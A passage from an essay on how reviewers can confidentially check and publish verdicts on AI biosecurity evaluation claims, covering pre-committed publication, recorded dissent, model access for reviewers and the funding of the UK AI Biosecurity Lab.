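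Before a trial, a research group should promise to publish a short verdict whatever the result, and agree with its advisers on how much detail the verdict will contain. If the group published only the trials in which AI made no difference, readers would guess why it withheld the others, and the public record would make AI look safer than it is.

### The evidence may have to stay private

A writer who stops short of giving instructions may have to make a claim without showing the best evidence for it. The usual remedy is for reviewers to examine the evidence confidentially and publish their verdict. The reporting standard from McCaslin and colleagues recommends this to AI developers, and it would also work for claims by researchers or campaign groups. An invented verdict might read: "We examined the full results and repeated part of the analysis. They support a rise of at least ten percentage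 points. Six of us agree, and one thinks the trial was too small."

In such a verdict, reviewers address the exact claim, state what they did and record any dissent. The NSABB disclosed its dissent when it announced its 12 to 6 vote on one of the bird flu papers. McCaslin and colleagues similarly ask developers to describe any notable disagreements about what their results mean. But their standard covers only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could follow it perfectly and still have run a poor test. Reviewers therefore need the authority to criticise the test itself.

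Reading documents may not be enough to check a claim. Only independent tests exposed the mistake about the toxin withheld in 2013. Reviewers of a claim about AI would similarly need access to the model or the raw data, and enough time to use it.

It also matters who pays the reviewers. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the United Kingdom has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, partly to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The lab might be able to provide such verdicts, but it is unclear whether it will publish any. The government is contributing £100 million, while OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million, so companies whose models the lab might have to judge could give it twice as much as the government.
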